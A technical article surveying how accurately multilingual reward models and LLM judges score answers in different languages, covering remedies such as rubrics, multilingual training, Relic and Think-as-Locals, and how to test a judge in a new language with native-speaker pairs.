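The rest comes from individual answers that a classifier scores unusually high or low in one language. After the correction, such differences make up 18.8% of the variation in scores on average, from 10.8% for BTRM to 25.3% for Skywork-Gemma. No threshold can fix them, but they don't necessarily favour one language over another. With only 100 answers per language in each category, and assuming normally distributed scores, random differences of this size would alone produce a gap of roughly 10 points. Much of the remaining gap, which averages 11.6 points, could therefore be due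 to chance.

A more serious risk is that the developer estimates the offset from only good or only bad answers. In the example where scores move towards the middle, the bad Hindi answer scores 0.6 points more than the bad English one. A developer who saw only bad answers would subtract 0.6 from every Hindi score, which would lower the good Hindi answer from 1.4 to 0.8. With a threshold of 1, that answer would pass before the correction and fail after it. To avoid this, the developer needs both good and bad answers in each language.

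Those answers must also be equally good in every language. A developer who estimated the offsets from a chatbot's own output would mistake any real weakness in its Hindi for harsh scoring, and lower the Hindi threshold to compensate. Parallel text avoids this if the translations are sound. Hada and colleagues instead recommend calibrating judges against native speakers' scores, especially for low-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet.

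Separate thresholds also require the system to identify the language of each text, and text that mixes languages can defeat this step.

Finally, no offset helps if the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. In some tests in *Fairness or Fluency?*, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B did little better than guessing in Swahili and Yoruba. With a separate threshold for Yoruba, such a judge could pass the same share of answers as in English, but the Yoruba answers it passed would be close to a random selection.

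## What makes judgments in unfamiliar languages more accurate?

A judge that ranks Yoruba answers almost at random has to be improved, because no threshold can make it accurate. For languages with plenty of text online, switching to a newer base model has helped at least as much as special training. In low-resource languages, the best-documented remedy raised accuracy from about 53% to 65%, a useful gain that still leaves the judgments far from reliable.

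### Newer and larger base models

The comparison by Anugraha and colleagues includes two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, before and after the training that produced mR3. Besides the usual benchmarks, it uses IndoPref, a set of 4,099 Indonesian preference pairs with human labels (accuracy in %):

| Judge | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref | English RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.2 | 78.0 | 70.0 | 80.6 |
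| Qwen2.5-14B with mR3 training | 85.4 | 81.5 | 68.1 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.5 | 84.3 | 73.2 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3-14B with mR3 training | 89.2 | 86.1 | 74.1 | 90.8 |

Without any judge training, Qwen3-14B beats its predecessor of the same size by 11 points on M-RewardBench. It also beats the trained version of that predecessor on all four tests.

Most of this gain has little to do with other languages, since Qwen3 also gained 9 points in English. Unlike Qwen2.5, Qwen3 reasons at length before its verdict, and reasoning pairs make up half of M-RewardBench. Classifiers have improved too, since the English-trained Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 12 points higher than URM. Both its preference data and its base model are newer, so either could be the reason.

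Using a larger model helps less. Increasing Qwen3's size from 4 to 14 billion parameters raises its accuracy by about 4 points on both multilingual benchmarks, but each judgment requires more computation.

A base model built for many languages isn't necessarily a better judge. *M-Prometheus* trained four base models on the same English feedback. Qwen2.5-7B reached 78.2% on M-RewardBench, ahead of Aya-Expanse-8B (73.3%) and EuroLLM-9B (72.5%), although those two were pretrained on relatively more non-English text.

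### Writing the criterion into the prompt

The easiest way to improve accuracy may be to tell the judge what to look for. Qwen2.5-14B scored 68.2% on MM-Eval in *M-Prometheus* but 78.0% in tests by Anugraha and colleagues, who gave their judges a rubric with each pair. In their sample rubric for a safety question, the judge must first check whether an answer properly refuses harmful requests, and only then consider helpfulness and relevance.

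The rubric probably explains much of the difference, because in *M-Prometheus* the same model chose the refusal in only 57% of English safety pairs and 34% of Basque ones. But neither team compared the two prompts directly, and the papers may average MM-Eval differently. On M-RewardBench, the model scored slightly lower with the rubrics (77.2% versus 80.8%).

The rubrics also gave the judge a good idea of which quality was being tested, because GPT-4.1 wrote them from each benchmark's task description and the domain of the pair. A developer who scores real conversations doesn't know in advance which requests are dangerous, and would need one rubric for all of them.

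The rubric's language matters less than one might expect. Anugraha and colleagues compared three set-ups, always leaving the user's request and the answers in their original language:

- English rubric and English reasoning
- translated rubric and English reasoning
- translated rubric and reasoning in the user's language

Models judged most accurately when the instructions and their reasoning were all in English, and slightly less accurately when the rubric was translated but they still reasoned in English. They were least accurate when they reasoned in the user's language, but training improved this approach the most. After training, models reasoning in the user's language were more accurate than untrained models reasoning in English.

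There is still a case for writing explanations in the user's language, because users can read them. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated such explanations from 1 to 3. Those from mR3 averaged 2.78 for factual accuracy and 2.67 for logic, while those from untrained Qwen3-14B averaged about 2.05 for both. The ratings are weak evidence about any single language because there were, on average, fewer than two raters for each.

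### Training a judge on feedback in several languages

The M-Prometheus judges started from Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their training data combined existing English feedback with new examples in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the instructions in each language, five answers of different quality to each instruction, and English feedback on every answer. This gave 10,000 graded answers and 10,000 comparisons per language. Another 80,000 examples contained translations of different quality, also written and graded by Claude.

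The effect on the largest judge varied enormously between MM-Eval's categories (accuracy in %):

| Category and language | Qwen2.5-14B | M-Prometheus 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, English | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Safety, Basque | 34.4 | 94.6 |
| Safety, Swahili | 45.2 | 94.6 |
| Language mixing, Basque | 62.1 | 64.5 |
| Reasoning, Swahili | 72.6 | 76.3 |
| Chat, English | 74.2 | 61.9 |
| Chat, Chinese | 87.8 | 73.2 |

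Training seems to have changed the judge's criterion for safety more than its comprehension of Basque. Qwen2.5's safety accuracy rose by 60 points in Basque, but it also rose by 34 points in English. The training data contain no Basque, and the judge hardly got better at noticing foreign words in Basque answers. Before training, it could apparently tell a Basque refusal from a harmful answer, perhaps partly because one was written more smoothly, but it often preferred the harmful answer.

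On M-RewardBench's safety pairs, M-Prometheus averages 82.5% in Arabic, Czech, French, German, Greek and Hebrew, compared with 80.0% for the untrained model. Some of these pairs count a needless refusal as the worse answer, so M-Prometheus doesn't simply favour every refusal. But training lowered its accuracy on the hard chat pairs in the same six languages from 59.5% to 51.0%, about the level of guessing. On IndoPref, Anugraha and colleagues measured 48.2% for M-Prometheus 14B, compared with 70.0% for its base model.

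### Is new feedback better than translated feedback?

*M-Prometheus* concludes that developers should generate feedback directly in each language instead of translating English feedback. To test this, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on different mixtures. They also had each judge pick the best of 30 answers from a small chatbot in French, Chinese and Hindi. The win rate compares the chosen answers with the chatbot's ordinary ones, so 50% means no improvement (all figures in %):

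| Added to the English feedback | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.6 | 78.2 | 61.4 |
| Translated feedback, 3 languages | 62.8 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| New feedback, 3 languages | 64.8 | 76.9 | 68.7 |
| New feedback, 5 languages | 66.2 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| Graded translations | 67.5 | 78.0 | 59.7 |

New feedback in three languages does 2 points better than translated feedback on MM-Eval and in the win rate, but about 1 point worse on M-RewardBench, which is itself a translated test. These differences are small for a conclusion that the paper calls crucial. Different models also wrote the two kinds of feedback. GPT-4 wrote the English feedback that was translated and Claude wrote the new feedback, so the gains may simply come from Claude writing better examples.

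The graded translations had a more specific effect, raising accuracy at spotting foreign words in Basque answers from 50.0% to 75.3%, although none of the translations were into Basque. Comparing source texts with their translations presumably trains a judge to detect words in the wrong language. The finished 7B judge, trained on all the data together, reached only 59.6%, so mixing the data removed most of this gain.

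Pairwise accuracy can also be a poor guide to a judge's win rate. Hercule, an earlier multilingual judge trained only to grade single answers, is no better than chance on MM-Eval (49.2%). Yet it achieved a win rate of 64.9%, slightly higher than M-Prometheus 14B (64.4%). In the win-rate test, the judges graded each answer separately, as Hercule was trained to do.

### How multilingual is a 72-language training set?

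For mR3, Anugraha and colleagues started with more than 3 million existing examples, including human preferences, exam questions, maths, code and safety labels. They had GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's larger open model, reason about each example in all three language set-ups, and kept only the examples it judged correctly every time. They then removed those that the smaller GPT-OSS-20B solved in all five attempts, which left 441,199. They selected 100,000 of these, favouring harder ones, and trained the Qwen models to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and verdicts. The training examples were ordered from easiest to hardest.

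The 100,000 examples cover 72 languages very unevenly. Joshi and colleagues (2020) group languages into classes from 0 to 5 by how much data is available, and 95% of the examples are in languages of class 4 or 5. The 21 languages in classes 0 to 2 have 33 examples between them. The selection process may have made this imbalance worse, since an example was kept only if the teacher model could already judge it while reasoning in that language.

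Results on languages with almost no training examples therefore depend on transfer. MM-Eval includes some such languages, such as Swahili, but most of its languages have far more data. Training raised accuracy on MM-Eval by 2 to 3 points for all three sizes of Qwen3. On M-RewardBench, it raised accuracy by 3.1 points for the 4B model, 1.9 for the 8B and 0.7 for the 14B. A trained 8B judge is about as accurate there as an untrained 14B one, which may justify the cost of training for a developer who scores millions of answers.

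Anugraha and colleagues also used mR3 to train a chatbot with DPO, which raised its win rate against GPT-4.1-mini across 23 languages from 39.1% to 45.2%. Using NVIDIA's Nemotron-Multilingual as the reward model instead raised it to 47.0%, although Nemotron is almost 10 points less accurate than mR3 on MM-Eval. The chatbot trained with mR3 did better at maths and general knowledge. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and its own answer always came first, which tends to favour it, but this applied to both chatbots.

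### Human preferences in more languages

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Multilingual on *HelpSteer3-Preference*, its dataset of human comparisons in English and 13 other languages. Anugraha and colleagues tested both this judge and NVIDIA's English-only version. The multilingual version is 0.8 points more accurate on M-RewardBench and on MM-Eval, but also 0.9 points more accurate in English. On IndoPref, it is 1.2 points less accurate.

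In these tests, the extra languages therefore helped no more outside English than in English. But the tests could easily miss a benefit from the new human preference data, because the dataset has few Indonesian comparisons and M-RewardBench's labels come from English. CheemsRM's lead on Chinese prompts is more encouraging.

Cost is the main obstacle. If a small language needed as many human labels as the 38,000 used for CheemsRM, few developers would pay for them.

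### Borrowing examples from a related language

*Relic* puts labelled examples before the answer that a reward model has to score, without changing the model. It targets low-resource Indian languages, such as Bodo and Santali. For a question in Bodo about how to hotwire a car, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored an unsafe answer higher (−2.45) than a safe one (−3.64), though it ranked the same answers correctly in English and Hindi.

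The examples come from related languages that the reward model knows better, such as Hindi or Bengali. A small model called a retriever chooses them, and it learns what to choose in four steps:

1. Take an answer in Bodo that already has a label, good or bad.
2. Find the 25 most similar good answers and the 25 most similar bad ones in the related language, and combine them into 625 pairs of one good and one bad example.
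3. Put each pair in front of the Bodo answer and let the reward model score it.
4. Train the retriever to prefer the pair that moved the score furthest in the right direction.

If $l$ is +1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one, the best pair $e$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\tilde e = \arg\max_{e}\; l \cdot r([e,x],\,y)$$

The method needs labelled answers, and the team used 1,000 in each target language and 5,000 in each related one. The good and bad examples don't have to answer the same question, so nobody needs to collect preference pairs in Bodo.

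Relic was tested with two classifiers on translations of three English preference datasets. For Bodo answers from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, the 3B classifier was right 54.6% of the time without examples, 57.3% with the best earlier trained retriever, and 67.4% with Relic. The reported gains of 12.8% and 10.1% are therefore percentage points. Average accuracy rose from 52.7% to 65.0% across all 24 combinations of dataset, classifier and language (Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia). Under the normal-distribution assumption used earlier for ArmoRM, this increase would raise the share of the possible improvement that best-of-N achieves from 8% to about 45%.

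It is less clear that the reward model understands Bodo any better. When the system is in use, the retriever has to find examples that raise the scores of good answers and lower those of bad ones. It doesn't see the labels, so it can do this only by distinguishing good answers from bad ones by their text. The retriever may therefore have become a classifier itself, trained on 1,000 labelled Bodo answers. Training an ordinary classifier on the same labels would show how much the examples add, but the paper compares Relic only with other ways of choosing examples.

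The two answers in a pair also get different examples in their prompts. Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only when the prompt is the same, so the offsets may not cancel.

Labelling takes less work than collecting preferences, but scoring every combination for 1,000 answers takes 625,000 runs of the reward model per related language. The scoring must be repeated for each new reward model. The model also has to process eight extra examples for each later judgment.

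### Making a judge write down cultural criteria

Zhang and colleagues, who built the cultural benchmark CARB, developed a training method called Think-as-Locals. The judge writes criteria that suit the culture in question, then picks one of two answers. Training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the judge's choice against a known label. The judge analyzes the same pair several times, and training makes the analyses with rewards above the group's average more likely.

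The reward has two parts. A correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. The other part measures whether the written criteria $z$ were any use. For a prompt $q$, answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a correct verdict $j$ consisting of $|j|$ tokens, it is

$$R_{\text{appr}} = \frac{1}{|j|}\sum_{t=1}^{|j|}\Big[p(j_t \mid q,y_1,y_2,z,j_{<t}) - p(j_t \mid q,y_1,y_2,j_{<t})\Big]$$

If the criteria raise the probability of a one-token verdict from 60% to 90%, they score 0.3. Empty remarks about respecting local customs would score close to zero.

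The team tested the method in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese (accuracy in %):

| Judge | CARB | M-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6 | 77.1 |
| RM-R1-7B | 54.6 | 77.8 |
| RM-R1-7B, retrained in a comparable set-up | 75.5 | 79.2 |
| Think-as-Locals 7B | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Think-as-Locals 32B | 84.3 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 76.0 | 92.3 |

The 7B judge gained 16 points on CARB and overtook a model more than 30 times its size. But RM-R1, another judge without the special reward, came within about 3 points of the 7B judge after the researchers retrained it comparably. So the training data, which included cultural preferences, probably account for most of the gain. The researchers curated part of these data themselves, which may also give their judges an advantage on their own benchmark.

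The trained judge's scores depended more on substance than the base model's did. They changed more when the researchers altered the central cultural fact in an answer, and less when the researchers rephrased the answer or left out the country's name. Rewarding a judge for its verdicts can teach it to use its existing knowledge of Japan, but it is a slow way to teach new facts. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit extends to cultures outside the training data.

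### Translating the answer into English first

A developer can also translate the prompt and the answer into English before the judge evaluates them. A perfect translation of a translated benchmark would recover the English original, so a judge's accuracy on the original gives a rough idea of how much this could help. ArmoRM was about 21 points less accurate on the Chinese pairs than on the English ones, so translation could improve its accuracy by up to that much. Qwen3-14B was only 1.3 points more accurate in English than on M-RewardBench, which leaves almost nothing to gain.

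On the Korean exam questions that Son, Ko and colleagues used, translating the solutions into English raised the reward models' average accuracy by only about 1 point. Translation was hardly worthwhile for a well-supported language and a task where only correctness matters.

Translation into English could help more with English-trained safety filters such as WildGuard, which missed most toxic prompts in Arabic. Even a mediocre translation would probably preserve most threats and insults well enough for WildGuard to catch many more of these prompts. Translating everything into English would also reduce the score differences between languages that make a single threshold unfair.

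Translation hides some faults in an answer but not others. A false date or a dangerous instruction usually survives, but clumsy grammar often disappears because translation programs tend to produce fluent English even from clumsy text. A Korean answer in an insultingly familiar tone may come out polite. If a Basque answer slips into English halfway through, the translation hides the switch because it is entirely in English. A judge that sees only the translation therefore can't score the coherence or politeness of the original.

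Translation can also introduce errors, as it did in MGSM's mistranslated maths problems, and it is least reliable in the languages where judges need the most help. Relic didn't compare its method with translating Bodo answers into English. Even if it had, its test would have made translation look better than it is, because the Bodo text was itself translated from English.

One compromise is to judge an answer's content from a translation and its language quality from the original. This takes two judgments and a translation for every answer, and judging language quality still requires a model that can read the original language.

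### Which remedy fits which failure?

Two further tests by Anugraha and colleagues separate criterion from knowledge unusually well. One measures how well a model detects toxic text in 27 languages (F1), and the other asks general and regional knowledge questions in 44 languages (accuracy, both in %):

| Model | Toxic text | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4 | 69.7 |
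| Qwen3-14B with mR3 training | 90.2 | 70.6 |

The newer base model scored much higher on knowledge but was worse at detecting toxic text. Training on mR3's data, half of which is safety examples, fixed the toxicity detection and raised the knowledge score by less than a point.

A newer model therefore doesn't fix a *criterion* failure. A clear rubric is the easiest thing to try, followed by training examples that show the right choice. M-Prometheus's results in Basque suggest that these examples can be in other languages. But if the standard itself is local, the labels have to come from people who live by it.

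A judge that lacks *local knowledge* needs a larger or newer base model, or the relevant facts supplied with the question. M-Prometheus, for example, can take a reference answer, but someone has to write it. Think-as-Locals helps when a judge has learned the custom but doesn't apply it.

*Comprehension* is hardest to improve in the languages that judges understand least. A newer base model or a translation system helps when there is enough text in the language to train it. For Bodo and Santali, Relic is the most promising of these methods, but judges using it still got about one in three pairs wrong.

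## How can a reward model be checked before it is used in a new language?

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, only a test in the new language can show whether the judge is good enough. A published benchmark score can't replace that test, because the evidence that multilingual benchmarks predict results comes from competition maths and cultural knowledge. It is weak evidence for everyday requests and doesn't cover harmful ones. A few hundred pairs labelled by native speakers give a rough estimate of how well a judge ranks answers, but using it for filtering or training requires separate tests.

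### Do benchmark scores predict results?

The clearest link between multilingual accuracy and usefulness comes from a best-of-32 test in competition maths by Son and colleagues, where MM-Eval scores predicted the results well ($R^2 = 0.848$) and M-RewardBench scores did not. But the test included only five reward models, so chance could have strongly affected both findings. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation with MM-Eval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. A correlation across five models also has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, so M-RewardBench could be a moderately good guide despite its result in this test. Gureja and colleagues say it is unclear whether high scores on their benchmark, M-RewardBench, lead to better chatbots.

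The later training experiment by Zhang and colleagues was larger, with 17 reward models. In it, the cultural benchmark CARB predicted results far better than M-RewardBench did. But the experiment measured success only on cultural and regional knowledge, and GPT-4o graded some of the answers. Both CARB and MM-Eval therefore predicted success on tasks much like their own, so a developer should give the most weight to a benchmark that resembles the intended use.

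Even in English, a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark does not reliably predict how well a chatbot will perform after reinforcement learning with that model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer version of the English benchmark, lists eight strong reward models that scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on it. The chatbots trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on other tests, and the best chatbot was trained with the reward model that had the lowest benchmark score.

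*R-Align* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B twice, once with Qwen3-14B as the judge and once with RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed in its average score across general tasks, science, coding and instruction-following. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to rise because the chatbot's answers got longer, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

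A benchmark built for a particular purpose may still predict poorly how reward models perform in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether judges match individual users' preferences, predicted the ranking of reward models in best-of-N sampling better than two rival benchmarks did. Even so, the rank correlation was only 0.26, and for reinforcement learning it was 0.37. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six models, so both are very uncertain.

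### How human disagreement limits accuracy

If people disagree about which answer is better, no judge can match all of them. Wu and colleagues cite figures showing that people agreed with one another 63% of the time on English summaries, 67% on Spanish ones, and 63% and 66% in two studies of dialogue. Their two language model judges agreed with people 59 to 69% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

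The highest possible accuracy can be above these rates. Suppose each pair has an answer that most people prefer, and each rater picks it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If two raters agree on 65% of pairs, the probability $q$ that a rater picks the more popular answer is about 0.77. A judge that always picked the more popular answer would therefore match a single rater's labels about 77% of the time.

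This assumes that every pair is equally contested. If 30% of pairs have an obvious winner and raters choose at random on the rest, two raters also agree 65% of the time, but then no judge can be expected to score above 65%. The real limit lies somewhere between 65% and the earlier figure. An accuracy of 72% on new labels from native speakers may therefore be the best a reward model can achieve, although it would be a poor result on maths solutions.

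Asking more people about each pair helps if most of them lean the same way. In the example with $q = 0.77$, a majority vote of three raters picks the more popular answer 87% of the time. Adding raters doesn't help with pairs on which people are evenly split, which the developer can mark as ties.

Clear instructions can also raise agreement. In *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), native speakers graded pairs of answers in 47 language varieties for fluency, tone, local tone and local factual accuracy. The researchers gave the raters detailed rubrics, screened out unreliable raters and trained experts in each language to give feedback. At least three people graded each pair, and their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84. An earlier multilingual dataset, Pariksha, reached 0.54, though its raters answered different questions. However, people may agree on how to apply a detailed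 rubric without agreeing on which answer they would rather have received.

### How many pairs does a test need?

If a judge ranks a share $p$ of $n$ pairs correctly, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For tests of different sizes, this gives (in percentage points):

| Pairs | Margin at 70% accuracy | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 63 (MM-Eval chat, per language) | ±11.3 | ±9.9 |
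| 100 | ±9.0 | ±7.8 |
| 296 (M-RewardBench ordinary chat) | ±5.2 | ±4.6 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | ±2.5 |
| 2,869 (all of M-RewardBench, per language) | ±1.7 | ±1.5 |

A judge that scores 80% on M-RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs in Turkish could have a true accuracy anywhere from 76% to 84%. MENLO covers more languages, but its test set has only about 38 pairs for each, so a judge that scores 60% in one of them has a margin of error of around 16 points. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs.

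The formula accounts only for chance in which pairs were selected for the test. It doesn't account for wrong labels, and it gives too small a margin of error if many pairs share a prompt, because those pairs aren't independent.

Comparing two judges on the same pairs can be more precise. Suppose judge A gets 80% of 296 pairs right and judge B gets 76%. If only A is right on 7% of the pairs and only B on 3%, the margin of error on the 4-point difference is about 3.6 points, so A is probably better. If their errors are unrelated, the margin is 6.7 points and the test can't show which is better. The same applies to one judge tested in two languages, so it helps to use parallel pairs when measuring how much accuracy drops from English.

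### Ranking: pairs from native speakers

To test how well the reward model ranks answers, a developer should collect prompts that native speakers wrote, have the chatbot answer them in the language, and ask other native speakers which answers they prefer. These pairs can contain local facts, forms of address and the chatbot's own typical mistakes, much of which a translated benchmark lacks. They are also realistically difficult. Pairs from a much weaker chatbot would probably make the reward model look more accurate than it is, since bad answers are easier to spot.

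A test should show the judge answers the way it will see them in later use, either one at a time or side by side. On MENLO, GPT-4.1 predicted the human verdict (win, loss or tie) for 59% of pairs when it graded both answers side by side, but for only 42% when it graded each one alone. All eight models that Whitehouse and colleagues tested without extra training did 10 to 18 points better side by side. A side-by-side test can therefore overstate how well a judge will score single answers.

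A few hundred everyday prompts will contain few dangerous ones, so testing safety requires separate pairs of answers. The worse answer should be harmful in some pairs and a needless refusal in others.

### Filtering: parallel text

A threshold test needs the same answers in English and in the new language, including good and bad ones. The developer sets the threshold using some of the English answers, applies it to the rest in both languages, and compares the acceptance rates for good and bad answers separately. This reveals whether scores are shifted up or down in the new language, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. But a model that accepts the same harmful answer in both languages will look consistent, and translated answers leave out harms specific to the places where the new language is spoken.

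Testing a strict filter requires a large sample of harmful answers. A filter that lets through 1% of harmful answers will still block every one in a sample of 100 more than a third of the time. Even if a filter blocks all 100, the true share it lets through could be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

A system with a separate threshold for each language also needs to be tested on text that mixes languages. Zhou and colleagues took safety prompts in Hindi, wrapped them in English text and scored them with Skywork-Llama. They had set the thresholds at −22.06 for English and −13.45 for Hindi, so that half of the texts in each language would pass. An ordinary language detector labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English, so the lower English threshold applied to them. As a result, 75% of all the mixed prompts passed instead of 50%.

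### Coherence: deliberately damaged answers

To test coherence, a developer can damage good answers and check whether their scores fall. MM-Eval's shuffled exercises are an easy version of this test. Harder versions could reverse the steps of an argument, remove a "not", or give verbs the wrong endings. A native speaker should confirm that each edit made the text worse, because reordering sentences does not always do so.

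The size of the drop in score can mislead. If the same damage lowers an English answer's score by 3 points and a Swahili answer's by 0.5, the reward model may have failed to detect the fault in Swahili, or it may just use a narrower range of scores there. Counting how often the intact version scores higher than the damaged one avoids this problem.

Edits that preserve meaning are a useful control. If rephrasing a sentence changes the reward model's score as much as contradicting it does, as happened with the weaker models in the CARB experiments, the model is reacting to wording. Tests that use deliberately damaged text also can't show whether a reward model detects the stiff, translated-sounding prose that chatbots normally produce.

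### Training: people review the winners

Before training a chatbot with a reward model, a developer can have the reward model pick the best of N answers to each prompt and ask native speakers to compare each pick with a random answer from the same chatbot. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error near 50% is about 10 points, so the picks have to win about 60% of the time to show any benefit. With 250 comparisons, the margin is about 6 points.

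Repeating the test with 4, 16 and 64 answers per prompt gives an early warning that the reward model's errors can be exploited. The winning answers' scores will rise with the number of answers, but if native speakers start to like the winners less, the higher scores are coming from the reward model's errors.

Another language model can't fully replace the human reviewers. Whitehouse and colleagues used a judge trained on MENLO to improve a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B. Human raters and language models both scored the improved chatbot higher, but the language models' scores rose by 0.6 more.

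Best-of-N leaves the chatbot unchanged, so it may not reveal a collapse like the one in *R-Align*. A short trial training run can reveal one if the developer regularly tests the chatbot on something other than the reward. Answer length is also worth recording, given what happened with the smaller reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade*.

Translating only the answer while keeping the prompt fixed can show whether a chatbot could earn higher rewards by switching languages. CARB ran this test with ten languages. The consistency of the scores varied with both the reward model and the prompt's language, and two classifiers tended to favour English.

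The CROCO experiments suggest that a preference for answers in the wrong language could harm a chatbot's performance. Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot on pairs in which the rejected answer was in the prompt's language and the chosen answer was in a different language. Its results got worse in six of seven languages, with the largest drop, 4.7 points, in French.

### What can someone test without reading the language?

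A developer who can't read the language can find reasons to reject a reward model, but showing that the model is good requires the opinion of someone who can read the answers. The developer can run the threshold test on parallel text without such a reader if the translations are sound. They can also use that text to measure how often the model's verdicts match its verdicts in English, and low agreement is a warning sign.

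Length bias is also easy to check. In Wu and colleagues' dialogue data, the reward models agreed with a simple rule based on length in 72.6% of cases, compared with the roughly 56.6% that their accuracy alone would predict. Length probably influenced their choices, though it was not the only factor. With a generative judge, the developer can also swap the order of the two answers and count how many verdicts change.

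A program can create some of the flawed answers needed for a coherence test, for example by swapping paragraphs between answers or inserting English sentences. However, it can't reliably introduce subtle grammatical errors in a language the developer doesn't know.

Checking grammar and tone requires native speakers rather than people reading machine translations. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that scores became unreliable when a reward model judged answers translated into English, and suggests that translation had distorted the answers. The same distortion would affect a person reading the translations. A hundred answer pairs labeled by native speakers are enough to distinguish a reward model that is right 80% of the time from one that performs at chance.
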